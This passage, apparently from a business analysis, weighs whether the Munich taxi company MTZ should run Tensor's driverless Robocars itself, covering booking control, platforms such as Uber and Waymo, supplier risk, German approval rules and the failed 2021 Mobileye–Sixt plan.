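The main reason for MTZ to run the autonomous taxis itself is that the company that takes the bookings can set the terms for the others. If passengers book through another company's app, that company can send them to a different fleet when MTZ asks for more money. If it kept 20 percent of fares, it would take €24,000 per car each year, based on the €30 an hour and 4,000 hours a year assumed earlier. That is more than three times the €7,000 that MTZ could afford for Tensor's subscription in the middle case.

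Booking data would also help MTZ decide which roads to put into the operating area first and how many supervisors to have on duty, because it shows when hospitals, hotels and trade fairs need taxis. A company that only cleaned and charged the cars would probably not see this data. MTZ's brand matters less by itself, but it could reassure passengers, particularly older ones who book by phone, that someone in Munich will answer if the car stops.

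Keeping its customers helps MTZ less if it has too few of them. If 500 Robocars each made 16 trips a day, as Waymo's cars do, MTZ would need 8,000 trips a day, more than the regular customers of about 90 taxis could provide. People already have Uber's app on their phones, so a visitor from Madrid or San Francisco doesn't need to learn a new one. Waymo is also trying to attract people whom taxis sometimes serve badly. On Waymo's Munich page, Maik Schubert, who heads a guide dog school, says driverless cars could remove some of the barriers that guide dog users face with taxis.

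MTZ could give its own customers priority and accept app bookings when cars would otherwise stand idle. After VAT and a 20 percent commission, it would keep about €15 of a €20 taxi fare. Because MTZ would already be paying for the car, the supervisor and the subscription, most of that would help cover these fixed costs. App bookings would therefore be more profitable for a driverless taxi than for one with a driver, whose wages rise with every extra hour.

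One way to get such bookings is through the Lyft platform in every Robocar. Lyft has owned FreeNow, an app for booking taxis in German cities, since 2025. Before signing, MTZ should find out whether it can switch off the Lyft connection and which trip data would go to Lyft. Otherwise a competitor might learn where MTZ's customers travel, even if they kept booking through MTZ.

MTZ's dependence on a single supplier, Tensor, is a more serious weakness of its plan. Uber has two developers for Munich alone, so it can continue if one fails. If Tensor failed, MTZ could switch to another company's software only after that company adapted its system to Tensor's sensors and the car received a new approval.

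Buying from two suppliers would reduce this risk, but MTZ would need two sets of spare parts, two training programmes and separate approvals. A contract that lets MTZ return the cars if Tensor cannot maintain them would be more realistic for a company of its size. That would favour a subscription that includes the cars, even at a higher price.

MTZ would avoid most of the investment if it serviced cars owned by a platform instead of buying its own, which would cost an estimated €87.5 million for 500 cars. It would still need a depot, chargers and staff, but it would receive a fee whether or not the cars were full. Waymo has chosen such an arrangement for London, where the mobility company Moove will operate the fleet, according to *Robotaxis*. Waymo has also promised to invest in local fleet operations in Munich, so there may be similar work for a local company there.

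German law would give that company other work besides cleaning, because someone has to check the cars every morning, inspect them every 90 days and provide technical supervisors. Someone must also hold a passenger transport licence and run the service in their own name, which is why Uber works with licensed hire-car and taxi companies in Germany. However, a platform with its own licence could replace its service company when the contract ran out, and the service company would then have no customers for its depot.

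Waiting has advantages. By 2028 MTZ might know whether Waymo had gained German approval, how many cars one supervisor could handle, and whether the EU had raised its limit of 1,500 cars a year. Driverless cars might also be cheaper, and MTZ might be able to inspect used ones.

The risk is that passengers get used to another service first. With hire-car licences, Waymo could also undercut MTZ's regulated taxi fares at quiet times. A taxi company that waited too long might be left with only the servicing work.

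Signing the letter of intent differs little from waiting, since MTZ can probably still withdraw. The hard choice will come when Tensor asks for a deposit or a minimum order. MTZ would do best to keep its customers, open its spare capacity to the apps, and put off buying many cars until a small fleet has run without drivers.

### What the interested parties want

The taxi associations seem more worried about platforms than about driverless technology. VSPV's demands for the next reform, for instance, concern ride-hailing and booking platforms rather than driverless taxis. Beiner signed the letter with Tensor on behalf of MTZ, so it does not commit the rest of the trade to the operator-run model.

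Müller reports that Uber no longer develops driving systems and instead connects other companies' cars to its app. Uber therefore gains if many developers compete to supply cars and people keep booking them through its app. Some developers like this arrangement too. Yong Gessner, who heads the European driverless business of the Chinese company Baidu, says in *Robotaxis* that Baidu works with Uber and Lyft in Britain because those platforms already have customers. This is the strongest evidence against relying on a taxi company's own customers, because Baidu could have launched its own app.

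*Robotaxis* is more favourable to local operators. It finds that technology companies usually run the fleets in the United States and China, while public transport companies often do so in Europe. In Hamburg, for example, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA and the city's transport company Hochbahn jointly operate the vehicles, and passengers are eventually meant to book through either MOIA's app or the public transport app. MTZ wants a similar arrangement, but in Hamburg the city provides the money.

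The University of St. Gallen produced the report with Mobileye, which supplies the driving system in Hamburg and sells to operators of this kind. The report's account of who runs which project is easy to check and probably reliable. But its call for a "European Way" of autonomous mobility also serves Mobileye's business, so it is not independent support for the operator-run model.

Independent evidence on which model earns more is hard to find, partly because Germany had no commercial robotaxi service by the summer of 2026. Reimer, commenting on safety and trust, points out that people behind the scenes still help driverless cars in difficulty, and argues that companies should be open about this. A local operator with a telephone line and staff nearby may find that easier than an app-based company would, but this is a guess, and nobody has yet tested passengers' reactions in Munich.

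### Mobileye and Sixt in 2021

Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, and Alexander Sixt, co-head of the car rental company Sixt, announced an earlier plan for driverless taxis in Munich at the city's IAA motor show on 7 September 2021. The service was to begin in 2022, using technology from Mobileye, which Intel owned. Passengers would book through Sixt's app or Moovit, an app belonging to Mobileye's group.

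According to Intel (2021), Mobileye would own the cars, and Sixt would maintain and operate them. The cars would carry both brands. Sixt would have kept access to its customers without paying for the fleet. That would have been safer for Sixt than buying the Robocars would be for MTZ.

The announcement began with the promise of a driverless service in 2022, but further down Intel described tests with early riders that year and commercial operation only after the authorities had approved it. MTZ's letter contains a similar condition but gives no date.

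The commercial service did not follow. *Robotaxis* found none in Germany almost four years after the promised start. Its list of Munich projects includes MINGA and Uber's work with Momenta, but nothing from Sixt. Mobileye helped produce the report and is unlikely to have left out a Munich service of its own. It is unclear whether any early riders took part in tests.

One likely cause of delay is that the ordinance setting out the approval procedure took effect only in 2022, although Germany had passed its law on autonomous driving by September 2021. Gelsinger praised the law for making the service possible, but the companies could not have known exactly what evidence the KBA would demand. Mobileye's role has also changed. In Hamburg it supplies sensors and software while other companies build and operate the vehicles, so it no longer has to pay for a fleet there.

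Tensor and MTZ start with some advantages over Mobileye and Sixt. The approval procedure now exists, other developers have obtained testing permits under it, and Tensor's factory partner has begun building the car. But Tensor and MTZ are weaker in other respects. Mobileye had Intel's backing and was already a large supplier to carmakers, while Tensor's finances are largely unknown and it has not yet delivered a car. Sixt was also much larger than MTZ and had experience buying and reselling cars in large numbers.
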